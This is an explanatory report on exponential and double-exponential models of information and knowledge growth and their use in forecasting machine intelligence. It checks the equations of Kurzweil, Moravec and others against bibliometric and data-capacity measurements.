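# Exponential models of information growth and the forecasting of machine intelligence

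## What does it mean to say that a society's information grows exponentially?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases at a rate proportional to its present size, as money does under compound interest and a colony of bacteria does while it has enough food. Since the 1940s, librarians, historians of science and computer scientists have described the information that a technological society records as growing this way, with the society adding to it faster as the stock gets larger. Some computer scientists and futurists then used this model of growth to estimate when machines will match human intelligence.

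Such estimates involve four quantities that writers often confuse. Information is recorded or stored data, counted in bits, documents or publications, regardless of its value. Knowledge is information that improves what a society can do. Printing the same result twice in a journal adds information but no knowledge. Computing power is the number of operations that machines can perform in a second, usually for a fixed sum of money. Intelligence is the hardest to define, but it is roughly the ability to solve problems in many fields, including unfamiliar ones. Forecasters typically start with documents or computer operations because these can be counted. They take growth in these counts as a sign that knowledge is growing too, assume that more knowledge yields better computers, and end with a claim about intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

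The four need not grow at the same rate. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), put the doubling time of computer hardware at 18 months and that of his field's scientific literature at about five years. At those rates, hardware improves about a thousandfold in 15 years, while the literature grows eightfold. Computing power also doesn't turn into intelligence by itself. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected hardware to become cheap on a fairly regular schedule, but he thought machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years to develop. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that several recent models of AI progress track the computational efficiency of AI systems because intelligence is so hard to measure, and that a model of intelligence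 itself is still missing.

### The equation and the doubling time

Write I for the amount of information a society has at time t. The basic model is

dI/dt = kI

The left side is the rate at which the society adds information, and the constant k is the growth rate. A society with twice as much information adds twice as much each year, so the yearly addition is always the same fraction of the information it already has.

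To find the stock at any date, divide both sides by I and integrate. This gives ln I = kt + constant, and if the stock at time zero is I₀, then

I = I₀·e^(kt)

where e is about 2.718. The doubling time T is the time at which I reaches 2I₀. Setting 2I₀ = I₀·e^(kT) and cancelling I₀ leaves

T = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

Because the initial amount I₀ cancels, a large library takes as long to double as a small one growing at the same rate. Fast growth is exponential only if the doubling time stays constant.

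The historian of science Derek Price put the doubling time of scientific journals at 15 years, according to RealKM's *A very short history of big data*. For a stock that doubles this often, k is 0.693/15, or about 0.046 a year. The stock grows by less than 5 percent a year, but after four doublings, or 60 years, it is 16 times its original size. It is about a thousand times its original size after 150 years and about a million times after 300.

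The growth rate and the doubling time are easy to confuse. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) applies the exponential model to data stored on the internet, assumes that the amount doubles every two years, and uses 2 as the growth rate. A growth rate of 2 a year would double the amount about every four months. The correct rate for a two-year doubling time is 0.693/2, or about 0.35 a year.

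When a quantity grows exponentially, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. With hardware doubling every 18 months, as Gray noted, the next 18 months bring as much new storage as all the storage ever built. The logarithm of an exponential is also a straight line, ln I = ln I₀ + kt, so a forecaster can plot the logarithm of past data against time, read k from the slope, and extend the line. Much of this method's appeal comes from its ease, but it has a weakness when the quantity has no natural unit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) remarks that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Whether intelligence grows exponentially therefore depends on the scale chosen. Bits and documents don't have this problem, because everyone agrees on what twice as many documents means.

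### From a growth law to a date

To forecast machine intelligence with this model, a forecaster chooses a growth law, measures its rate from past data, sets a threshold at which machine intelligence should appear, and calculates when the curve will cross that threshold.

Solomonoff's forecast shows all four, with computing power in place of information. His growth law was an exponential fall in the cost of computing, at a rate of one halving every four years. His threshold was the point at which $100 million would buy ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain. Together they would roughly equal the community of computer scientists. In 1985 he guessed that one such machine would cost $10 million, so ten thousand would cost $100 billion. The price had to fall by a factor of 1,000, which takes about ten halvings, or forty years. That put the threshold at 2025, after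 which he expected the machines themselves to make costs fall faster.

Critics of such forecasts usually attack one step and leave the others alone, so it helps to know which.

Some people reject the exponential growth law because they think discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out, or that growth will level off at a ceiling. Walsh gives a simple example of the first argument. Suppose an AI system improves itself forever, but each gain is half the size of the one before. The sum of the gains has a limit, so the system may never even double its original intelligence. Others argue that the exponential law predicts growth that is too slow, because the growth rate will itself increase if AI systems design their own successors.

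A forecaster can measure a growth rate accurately and still have counted the wrong thing. Henry Voos, a professor of library service at Rutgers University, made this complaint in *The Information Explosion; or, Redundancy Reduces the Charge!* (1971). He drew a sample of American articles from *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemical literature, and had a defense documentation center search for technical reports by the same authors. He found that 11 percent of the articles from 1955 and 27 percent of those from 1960 also existed as reports. Voos concluded that the explosion was one of paper, not information, a word he used for something closer to what this report calls knowledge. But if a fixed share of all documents are duplicates, the rest still double on the same schedule. The measured rate is too high only if the share of duplicates keeps rising, and Voos's two sample years are thin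 evidence for that.

A forecaster may also choose the wrong series. *Life Before Earth* (2013) calls predictions of a technological singularity flawed if they rest on the trend of a single technology, such as computer speed. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg warns that people who already expect a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one, and can unknowingly pick data points that suit those curves.

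A forecaster who equates a certain number of operations per second with a human mind is using something countable to stand for something that is not. Walsh challenges this with an example from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Forecasters need to answer this objection, but the example probably proves less than Walsh wants. In the same paper, he credits recent advances in speech and image recognition largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which in turn needed more processing power. Computing power did not produce those advances alone, but it contributed to much more than an increase in speed.

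The date is calculated from the other three steps, so it inherits all their errors. The only independent test is to wait until the date passes and compare the forecast with what happened. Anyone can now do this for earlier forecasts whose dates have passed.

### From von Neumann's remark to the models of 1985–2005

The word "singularity" entered this subject through a memorial article for John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. The wording is Ulam's, not a direct quotation from von Neumann. The sentence gives no equation or date and does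 not mention thinking machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, which would have ended the acceleration.

The *Oxford English Dictionary* traces the phrase "information explosion" to 1941, according to *OED Revisits “Information”* (2011). The president of the broadcaster NBC used it in a 1955 speech about television. In 1944 Fremont Rider, the librarian of Wesleyan University in Connecticut, estimated that American libraries would have to double their capacity every 16 years to hold all the works of value then appearing. The World Economic Forum's *A brief history of big data everyone should read* (2015) lists his estimate among the earliest attempts to measure the growth of information.

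The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Science, Government, and Information* (1963) warned that the growth of the literature could break science up into repeated findings and specialties that contradicted one another without anyone noticing. More documents would not help, since people can absorb only so much. The Committee wanted more scientists to spend their time sifting, reviewing and synthesizing what others had written, which in the terms used here means turning information into knowledge, and it wanted their colleagues to respect them for this work. It also thought that machines could make retrieval easier, though they were not always the remedy.

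The idea that machines could add to knowledge as well as retrieve it came from computing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. In 1985 Solomonoff wrote equations in which artificial computer scientists help to make computers cheaper. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1999 and 2003, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in 2001, published models in which growth in knowledge and growth in computing power reinforce each other. Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Ord describes the work of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil as a little-known literature that preceded the current wave of models, most of which borrow their equations from economics.

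### What "singularity" does and does not mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being finite or well defined. Walsh's example is 1/(1 − t), which equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and grows without limit as t approaches 1. The exponential function 2^t has no singularity. It equals 2 at t = 1 and keeps growing after that, but its value is always finite.

The technological singularity is a more loosely defined idea. It refers to a supposed period when machine intelligence makes change too fast for unaided humans to follow. Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in use.

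| Meaning | What its users expect |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Intelligence greater than human comes into existence |
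| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, and ends in a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment at which it begins to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date |

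Infinite progress is the only listed meaning of "technological singularity" that by definition requires a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. The inflexion point is nearly its opposite. Most writers mean accelerating change, a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion, and many mean several of these at once. Sandberg complains that the shared word has led critics to assume that every technological singularity involves an infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

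Even writers whose equations reach infinity do not expect this to happen in the world. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mark the place where the equations stop being valid. Ord, who uses "singularity" only in the mathematical sense, doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite, and holds that a model can still describe the years before it breaks down. This seems right, and physicists treat singularities in their own models the same way. For each forecast, a reader therefore has to check whether the date of the "singularity" is when an equation reaches infinity or when a curve crosses a threshold.

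Only the threshold is possible under the basic equation, dI/dt = kI, because its solution, I = I₀·e^(kt), is finite at every date. The curve also has no bend or corner where something new begins, since moving along it by one doubling time gives the same curve at twice the height. The steep part that seems to start near the right-hand edge of every such graph is a product of the graph's scale. The equation alone doesn't determine the threshold for machine intelligence, so the threshold has to come from another source.

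## Why would new knowledge arrive in proportion to existing knowledge?

The equation dI/dt = kI describes exponential growth but does not explain it. Ray Kurzweil offered an explanation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that people use what they know to build better computers, which help them learn more. His argument is specifically about knowledge of how to design and build computers, not information in general.

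### Kurzweil's two equations

Kurzweil writes V for the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W for the world's knowledge of how to make them. He assumes that computing power is proportional to this knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Replacing V in the second equation with c₁W gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

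This is the basic growth equation again, with c₁c₂ in place of k. Its solution is W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at time zero. Since V is a fixed multiple of W, computing power grows exponentially at the same rate.

The constant c₁ is the computing power that one unit of knowledge makes possible, and c₂ is the knowledge that one unit of computing power adds in a year. Neither has a definite value, because knowledge has no agreed unit. Halving the unit doubles the value of W, halves c₁ and doubles c₂, but it doesn't change the product c₁c₂, and only the product affects the growth rate. A forecaster can therefore calculate the product from computer prices alone. If V doubles every 18 months, c₁c₂ is 0.693/1.5, or about 0.46 a year.

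That makes the model hard to test, because any steady exponential growth in V can easily be fitted with a value for c₁c₂, whether or not growing knowledge caused it. To test the first equation, someone would have to measure W separately and check whether V rises in proportion to it.

The scientific literature is the obvious measure of W, but it fits the model badly. At the doubling times for hardware and literature in Gray's *What Next?*, V would rise as W to the power 10/3 rather than in proportion to it. The second equation also fails, because it requires the yearly output of papers per unit of computing power to stay constant, and at Gray's rates that output falls by a factor of about 128 in 15 years. Kurzweil could fairly reply that W stands for knowledge, not the information in papers. In that case, nobody has measured W, and V = c₁W remains an assumption.

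To find c₂, one would vary researchers' computing power and record how much more they learned, much as weather forecasters run a calculation for two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Differences in computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance, which supports Kurzweil's view that computers drive progress. But linear improvements in performance required exponential increases in computing power. Ten times the computing power cut the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and the next tenfold increase cut it by another third. If new knowledge of computer design depended on computing power in the same way, dW/dt would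 be proportional to the logarithm of V, and W would grow only slightly faster than a straight line.

These results probably understate c₂ in some fields, because they depend on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A player with a 242-point lead scores about four points for every one the opponent scores. Measured by these odds, ten times the computing power makes a program four times as strong, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. If dW/dt rose as V to the power 0.6 and V stayed proportional to W, knowledge would grow roughly as the 2.5th power of time. This is much faster than linear growth but slower than any exponential. Another limitation is that Thompson and his colleagues measured how well systems perform,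 which may overstate or understate how much their designers learned.

### Combining old ideas

Old knowledge can also produce new knowledge without computers. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, start from inventors, who make new ideas by combining ideas they already have. An inventor who knows more has more to combine. Their example is the Wright brothers, who worked out how to control an airplane by analogy with the way a rider actively balances a bicycle, the way birds adjust their wing tips to roll, and the vanes of a windmill, which suggested twisting the wings.

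Whether combining ideas produces exponential growth depends on how many combinations people try. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and twenty ideas form 190. If a fixed share of all possible pairs led to an invention each year, doubling the number of ideas would roughly quadruple the yearly additions, and growth would be faster than exponential. Growth is exponential if inventors try a fixed number of new combinations for each existing idea. This seems more realistic, since people have limited time and never try most pairs. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors also need new basic ideas from science, and scientists in turn depend on instruments that inventors have made.

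So there are at least two reasons to expect more knowledge to speed up discovery. But neither shows that doubling knowledge exactly doubles the rate of discovery, and growth is exponential only if the rate is proportional to existing knowledge.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) had already stated this feedback as a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up because the methods produced at one stage help create the next. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. When a process becomes more effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the growth rate itself.

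In one of his best-known claims, Kurzweil predicted that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. His figure matches a sum that credits each decade with the rate reached at its end. The same method reproduces his claim that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years, whereas smooth doubling gives about 30. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting assumption, since a "year of progress" has no agreed measure.

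*The Singularity Is Near* extends the law to the whole history of the universe, from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a future merger of human and artificial intelligence. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that this turns an observation about computer hardware into a purpose built into the universe. The objection is sound for the equations, which Kurzweil derives for computing. He remarks that the formulas for other kinds of evolution are similar, but V = c₁W has no obvious meaning for chemistry or for animals that don't build computers.

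### How growing resources produce a double exponential

Kurzweil's second step is to add the resources that people spend on computing, N, and to assume that these grow exponentially on their own:

N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the power of computers per unit of cost multiplied by the amount spent on them:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate is c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives

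W = W(0)·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

where exp[x] means e to the power x. This is double exponential growth. It is finite at every date, however far ahead. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has the same formula without the −1, which is also correct as long as the reader does not take W₀ there for the knowledge at time zero.

The 2001 essay uses a different formula, which raises a constant to a power proportional to t and then raises the result to another power proportional to t. This simplifies to exp(Ct²), in which the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. Sandberg repeats exp(Ct²) in his overview and also calls it a double exponential. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of progress in small arms, treats the double exponential and exp(Ct²), which it calls the "quadratic exponential", as separate models to test against data.

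Suppose knowledge starts with a doubling time of two years. The table shows the factor by which it grows if the growth rate stays constant, rises by equal steps, or doubles every ten years. The growth rates in the last two columns match each other at the start and again after ten years.

| Years | Constant growth rate | Growth rate rises by equal steps | Growth rate doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
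| 10 | 32 | 181 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1 million | 3.3 million |
| 30 | 33,000 | 190 billion | 1.6 quadrillion |

After ten years, the two accelerating curves are close enough that ordinary data errors can hide the difference, but after thirty years they differ by a factor of about 8,000.

Kurzweil's evidence for the double exponential is a set of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic graph, their speed per thousand dollars curves upward instead of following a straight line. He found a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the end of the century. Gray also thought progress was accelerating, but *What Next?* gives a doubling time of seven years for 1890 to 1960. Their estimates of how fast computers improved before transistors thus differ by more than a factor of two.

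The explanation has a larger problem. In Kurzweil's model the growth rate of V is c₁c₂N, so it should rise in proportion to resources. On the curve he fits to the century's machines, the growth rate rises only 3.4-fold in a hundred years, so resources should have risen 3.4-fold too. He put them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean nearly $300 billion a year in 1905, when computing consisted of mechanical calculators and machines for tabulating the census. Actual spending must have grown far more than that. The data may well follow a double exponential, but if they do, extra resources raised the growth rate much less than the model assumes.

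More recent writers also doubt that the acceleration has continued. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, expects high growth in computer hardware for perhaps another 20 years, but at a gradually falling rate. Thompson and colleagues likewise describe computer progress as slowing. Total computing power can still accelerate for a time if people spend more on it, as the builders of many of the systems in their study did. But this is growth in N, whereas a double exponential in V requires computers themselves to improve at a rising rate.

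### Should resources depend on knowledge?

Sandberg asks why N should grow independently of W. New knowledge enlarges the economy, and a larger economy can buy more computers, so N ought to depend on W. When Kurzweil states the law, he says that people add resources as computing becomes more cost-effective, but in his equation N depends only on time.

Including the feedback from knowledge (W) to resources (N) can change the result completely. If N is proportional to W, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Weaker feedback need not have this effect, although Sandberg states that any positive feedback from W to N would. If N grows only as 1 + ln W, more knowledge still brings more resources, but the solution is a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. Sandberg gives this equation and its solution when he describes Moravec's work. The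 outcome therefore depends on how strongly resources respond to knowledge, which Kurzweil's model leaves out because he fixes the path of N in advance.

### Do innovations add or multiply?

The other disputed link is between knowledge and computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil calls V = c₁W conservative, because the effects of independent innovations multiply. A chip technology that doubles the number of circuits in a given space and an algorithm that halves the work together make a computer four times as effective. Ten independent innovations that each double its effectiveness make it 1,024 times as effective.

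Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, took multiplication as his starting point. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, who had argued that automated design would speed up further automation but had given no equations. Moravec chose his units so that the constants disappear, and wrote

V = exp(W)

Each additional unit of knowledge, W, now multiplies computing power, V, by the same factor. If a constant number of people work without help from computers, knowledge grows at a steady rate, so dW/dt = 1, W = t and V = exp(t).

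Computing power therefore grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But knowledge grows linearly, since people learn the same amount every year however much they already know. This weakens the case for Kurzweil's model, because a century of exponential growth in computing power fits a constant rate of new knowledge just as well as a rate proportional to existing knowledge.

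The two models separate once computers start to contribute. Moravec considered the case in which humans keep working at a steady pace and computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = 1 + V

With V = exp(W), the solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Long before t = 0 this is almost the same as exp(t), but at t = 0 it becomes infinite. If computing power had been doubling every 18 months, it would still be only about 5 percent above the ordinary exponential six and a half years before the infinite date. Kurzweil's linear equation is therefore not just a cautious approximation to one in which innovations multiply, because it gives exponential growth instead of an infinite value at a finite date.

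Moravec soon called his assumption "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, so innovations are not fully independent. For example, a better sorting algorithm replaces the previous one, so the two gains do not multiply. People and computers may also need more time to search through a larger body of knowledge. He tried weaker versions, such as computing power that rises as the exponential of the square root of W, and found that the infinity remained. It disappeared when computing power was proportional to W, as in Kurzweil's model.

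The result was V = W², which surprised him, but he could justify it without any multiplying innovations. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge (W), total computing power (V) grows as the square of knowledge. This is a form of Sandberg's objection in which N is the number of computers.

### The argument from the value of networks

Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, who quotes the discussion, Kurzweil found it hard to justify a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to any power greater than one. He also thought infinite knowledge unlikely because, as he explains in his 2005 appendix, the universe appears to have finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect any such equation to fail eventually, but it doesn't show which equation holds before then.

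Kurzweil was willing to add a smaller term, W·ln W, which he took from a model of the value of networks. When the number of users doubles, a network's value to each user rises but does not double. He proposed that the value to each user grows as the logarithm of n, the number of users, so the value of the whole network grows as n·log n. By this formula, a network that grows from one million to two million users rises in value by a factor of 2.1. Under Metcalfe's law, which makes the value proportional to n², it would rise by a factor of four. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) also argued on several quantitative grounds that Metcalfe's law overestimates the value of a communications network and that n·log n is closer.

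That helps Kurzweil with networks, but less with knowledge. Odlyzko and Tilly were writing about the value of connections between people, whereas Kurzweil needs a rule for how fast a body of knowledge produces more knowledge. He would have to show that ideas benefit from one another as users of a network do, and his appendix only assumes it. The logarithm also creates a difficulty with units. A network has a natural unit, the user. Knowledge has none, and this was harmless in dW/dt = kW, where the unit cancels. It does not cancel in ln W. In Kurzweil's new equation,

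dW/dt = W + W·ln W

a starting stock of one unit grows, while a stock of 0.2 units shrinks, because 1 + ln 0.2 is negative. Yet the two numbers could describe the same knowledge in different units. The equation has a definite meaning only after someone explains what one unit of knowledge is.

### Checking the solution

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives W = exp(e^t) as the solution of this equation. To check it, let u = ln W. Then du/dt is (1/W)·dW/dt, and dividing the equation by W gives

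du/dt = 1 + u

If W(0) = 1, then u starts at zero, and the solution is u = e^t − 1. Therefore

W = exp(e^t − 1)

Moravec found this result in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), two years before Kurzweil's book. The appendix's exp(e^t) starts at 2.718 instead of 1 and solves a different equation, dW/dt = W·ln W, which lacks the first term.

The error does little harm because the printed formula is exactly e times the correct one at every date, so it has the same shape and is still a double exponential. A small change to the equation itself matters much more. Moravec showed that squaring the logarithm, so that dW/dt = W·(1 + (ln W)²), gives W = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at a finite date. The argument from networks would have to rule out the squared logarithm, but it is an analogy and can hardly be that precise.

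### What the exponential model assumes

Kurzweil's first model, dW/dt = c₁c₂W, rests on four assumptions.

- Knowledge is one homogeneous stock. A better algorithm and a better chip both add to W, and any unit of W is as useful as any other. Basnet and Magee report that performance improves by between 3 and 65 percent a year in different technologies, which means doubling times from about 23 years to little more than one. They attribute the differences partly to how strongly the parts of a device interact, since a change to one part of a tightly connected machine can force changes to the others.

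- Nothing is forgotten or becomes obsolete. Kurzweil supports this with the view of some evolutionary psychologists that the brain evolved by adding modules step by step. If a fixed share of knowledge became useless each year, growth would be slower but still exponential. With c₁c₂ at 0.46 and a loss of 5 percent a year, the doubling time would lengthen from 18 months to about 20. A rising share would do more damage.

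- The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are constant. A unit of knowledge always yields the same computing power, and a unit of computing power always yields the same new knowledge, however much people have already discovered. The oil company BP's drilling records give a counterexample from another field. Thompson and colleagues found that with the same computing power its success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year, because the easier wells had gone.

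- Inputs are unlimited. Researchers, money, energy and materials never hold growth back. Kurzweil argued that an evolutionary process largely supplies its own inputs, because each stage provides better tools for the next, and that the physical limits of matter and energy would not matter in this century. Better design tools do not by themselves provide money or electricity, however, and spending on computing can outgrow the rest of the economy only until it takes up most of it.

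## Has recorded information grown exponentially, and has knowledge kept pace?

A forecaster can extend the exponential model into the future only if the growth rate k stays constant for a long time. Derek Price began looking for such a rate in the scientific literature after he noticed a pattern on his bedroom shelves. According to Marchant (2010), in *Ancient scalpels and skulls*, Price was teaching at Raffles College in Singapore and reading at bedtime the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, a journal that began in 1665. He stacked the finished volumes in order, in piles that each covered the same number of decades, and each pile was twice as tall as the one before. He then counted papers in modern journals from several fields and found the same pattern.

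Price also analysed the references listed in the 1961 edition of the *Science Citation Index*. He concluded that science doubles in size every 10 to 15 years, according to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014). However, the unit he counted was not quite constant. For at least the first hundred years of the *Philosophical Transactions*, the editor printed letters he had received about talks, and scientists did not submit papers as they do now.

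### Three centuries of publications

Bornmann and Mutz counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a database of scholarly literature, and found that yearly output grew by 2.96 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 23.7 years. No database covers the early centuries well, so for those they used the 756 million references in these publications, sorted by the date of the cited work and going back to 1650. They used a regression to estimate both the growth rates and the years in which the rates changed. The yearly number of cited works had a doubling time of about 156 years until the 1750s, 30 years until 1926, and 9 years until about 2000.

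The last figure is probably much too short. Scientists mostly cite recent work, so a paper from 1850 is missing from the count unless somebody still cited it after 1980. Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge this. Their figure of 23.7 years has problems too, because the Web of Science covers only part of the literature and its owners keep adding journals. They cite a study by Michels and Schmoch, which found that the number of articles in the database rose by 34 percent between 2000 and 2008, but that growth in science alone would have raised it by only 17 percent. A 34 percent rise over that period implies a doubling time of 19 years, and a 17 percent rise implies one of 35.

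Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases to avoid depending on one: Web of Science, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions, which goes back to the seventeenth century. They used the cumulative total of publications instead of yearly output, and let each database have its own starting level and growth rate. A single exponential fitted to all the data grows by 4.10 percent a year and doubles in 17.3 years.

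A single exponential fits the growth of publications badly. Models in which the growth rate changes several times fit far better, and the best ones have four main periods. The number of publications doubled every 24.5 years until the end of the Napoleonic Wars, every 12.6 years during the Industrial Revolution, every 18.7 years between 1881 and 1952, and every 14.0 years after that. Growth was roughly exponential within each period, but the fastest rate was nearly twice the slowest. The rate was highest in the nineteenth century, so it did not rise steadily as it would in a double exponential. Bornmann and colleagues link the slower growth after 1881 to two depressions and two world wars, though they did not test this explanation. A single S-curve fitted worse than a single exponential for publications as a whole, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences.

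When k is constant, yearly output and the cumulative total grow at the same rate, but when output growth slows, the growth of the total takes a long time to reflect it. Suppose that output has always grown by 5.08 percent a year, the rate that Bornmann and colleagues found for the total since 1952, and then its growth slows to the Web of Science rate of 2.96 percent. Over the next 32 years, the total will still grow by an average of more than 4 percent a year. A forecaster who estimates k from the total could therefore miss a slowdown that long.

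The literature could be growing because each scientist publishes more or because there are more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues think the second is more plausible. They cite a study of more than 40,000 researchers, in which Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per researcher, adjusted for co-authors, did not rise during the twentieth century and mostly fell. This is evidence against the idea that existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to produce, which would lead us to expect more papers from each researcher, although a modern paper may contain more than an old one. k seems to depend heavily on how fast societies train and hire scientists, and therefore on budgets. It can vary widely even within one country. British publications grew by 2.62 percent a year during and just after the Second World War, 8.65 percent between 1959 and 1983, and 6.42 percent afterwards.

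### The world's capacity to store and send data

Scientific papers are a tiny part of recorded information. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tried to count nearly all of it. They estimated how many bytes the world could store and transmit with 60 analog and digital technologies between 1986 and 2007, and how many instructions its computers could carry out. To compare such different devices, they measured data in "optimally compressed" bytes, the size it would have after the best compression had removed its repetitions. Their estimates measure capacity, regardless of how much knowledge the data contains.

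General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year, two-way telecommunication by 28 percent, storage by 23 percent, and broadcasting by only 6 percent. Over 21 years, these rates multiply computing by about 15,000 and storage by about 77, but broadcasting by only 3.4. Mother Jones' *technological brain grows* (2011) quotes Hilbert and López calling such growth "clearly exponential". They may be right, but an average yearly rate is not evidence of exponential growth, because anyone can calculate one from the first and last values of any series.

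Their totals for 2007, which appear in Software Studies' *visualizing explosion of digital data* (2012), also show why it matters whether an estimate counts stored or transmitted data. The world could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes but transmit almost 2 × 10²¹, about seven times as much, so most of what it could transmit could not be kept. The equation dI/dt = kI describes an accumulating stock, so a figure for data traffic is the wrong input. Hilbert and López (2012) stress that the right method of counting depends on the research question.

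The table puts these measurements side by side, with the value of k that each implies.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time in years | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature (Price) | To about 1960 | 10–15 | 0.046–0.069 |
| Yearly publications in one database (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1980–2012 | 23.7 | 0.029 |
| Cited works by year of origin (Bornmann and Mutz) | 1926–2000 | 8.9 | 0.078 |
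| Total publications in four databases (Bornmann and colleagues) | 1670–2018 | 17.3 | 0.040 |
| The same, first period | 1675–1809 | 24.5 | 0.028 |
| The same, second period | 1815–1881 | 12.6 | 0.055 |
| The same, third period | 1881–1952 | 18.7 | 0.037 |
| The same, fourth period | 1952–2018 | 14.0 | 0.050 |
| Broadcasting capacity (Hilbert and López) | 1986–2007 | 11.9 | 0.058 |
| Storage capacity (Hilbert and López) | 1986–2007 | 3.3 | 0.21 |
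| Two-way telecommunication capacity (Hilbert and López) | 1986–2007 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| General-purpose computing capacity (Hilbert and López) | 1986–2007 | 1.5 | 0.46 |

The last row covers computers, which process information rather than record it. Even without that row, the doubling times range from less than 3 years to more than 24, so no single k describes the growth of a society's information. A forecaster who believes that machine intelligence will arrive when information has grown a thousandfold would predict a wait of about 33 years if information is measured by storage capacity, 140 years if it is measured by total publications since 1952, and 236 years if it is measured by yearly output in the Web of Science.

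### Coren's law of information growth

Although k changes from century to century, a single law might hold over a much longer period. In *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth*, Coren (2001), an electrical engineer at Drexel University, looked for one in the history of the universe. He numbered 13 events from 0 to 12: the Big Bang, the first life, the first complex cells, six stages of human ancestry from early mammals to modern humans, civilization, writing, printing and electronic computing. On a graph of the logarithm of each event's age against its number, the first eleven lie close to a straight line, with age falling by a factor of about 4.6 from one event to the next.

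Printing and computing were too recent to fit the line. Coren made them fit by measuring ages from 2135 instead of 2000. On the adjusted line, the gaps between events shrink towards zero as 2135 approaches, and the next great event is due around 2100. He takes this to mean that evolution may change its character, not that it will end.

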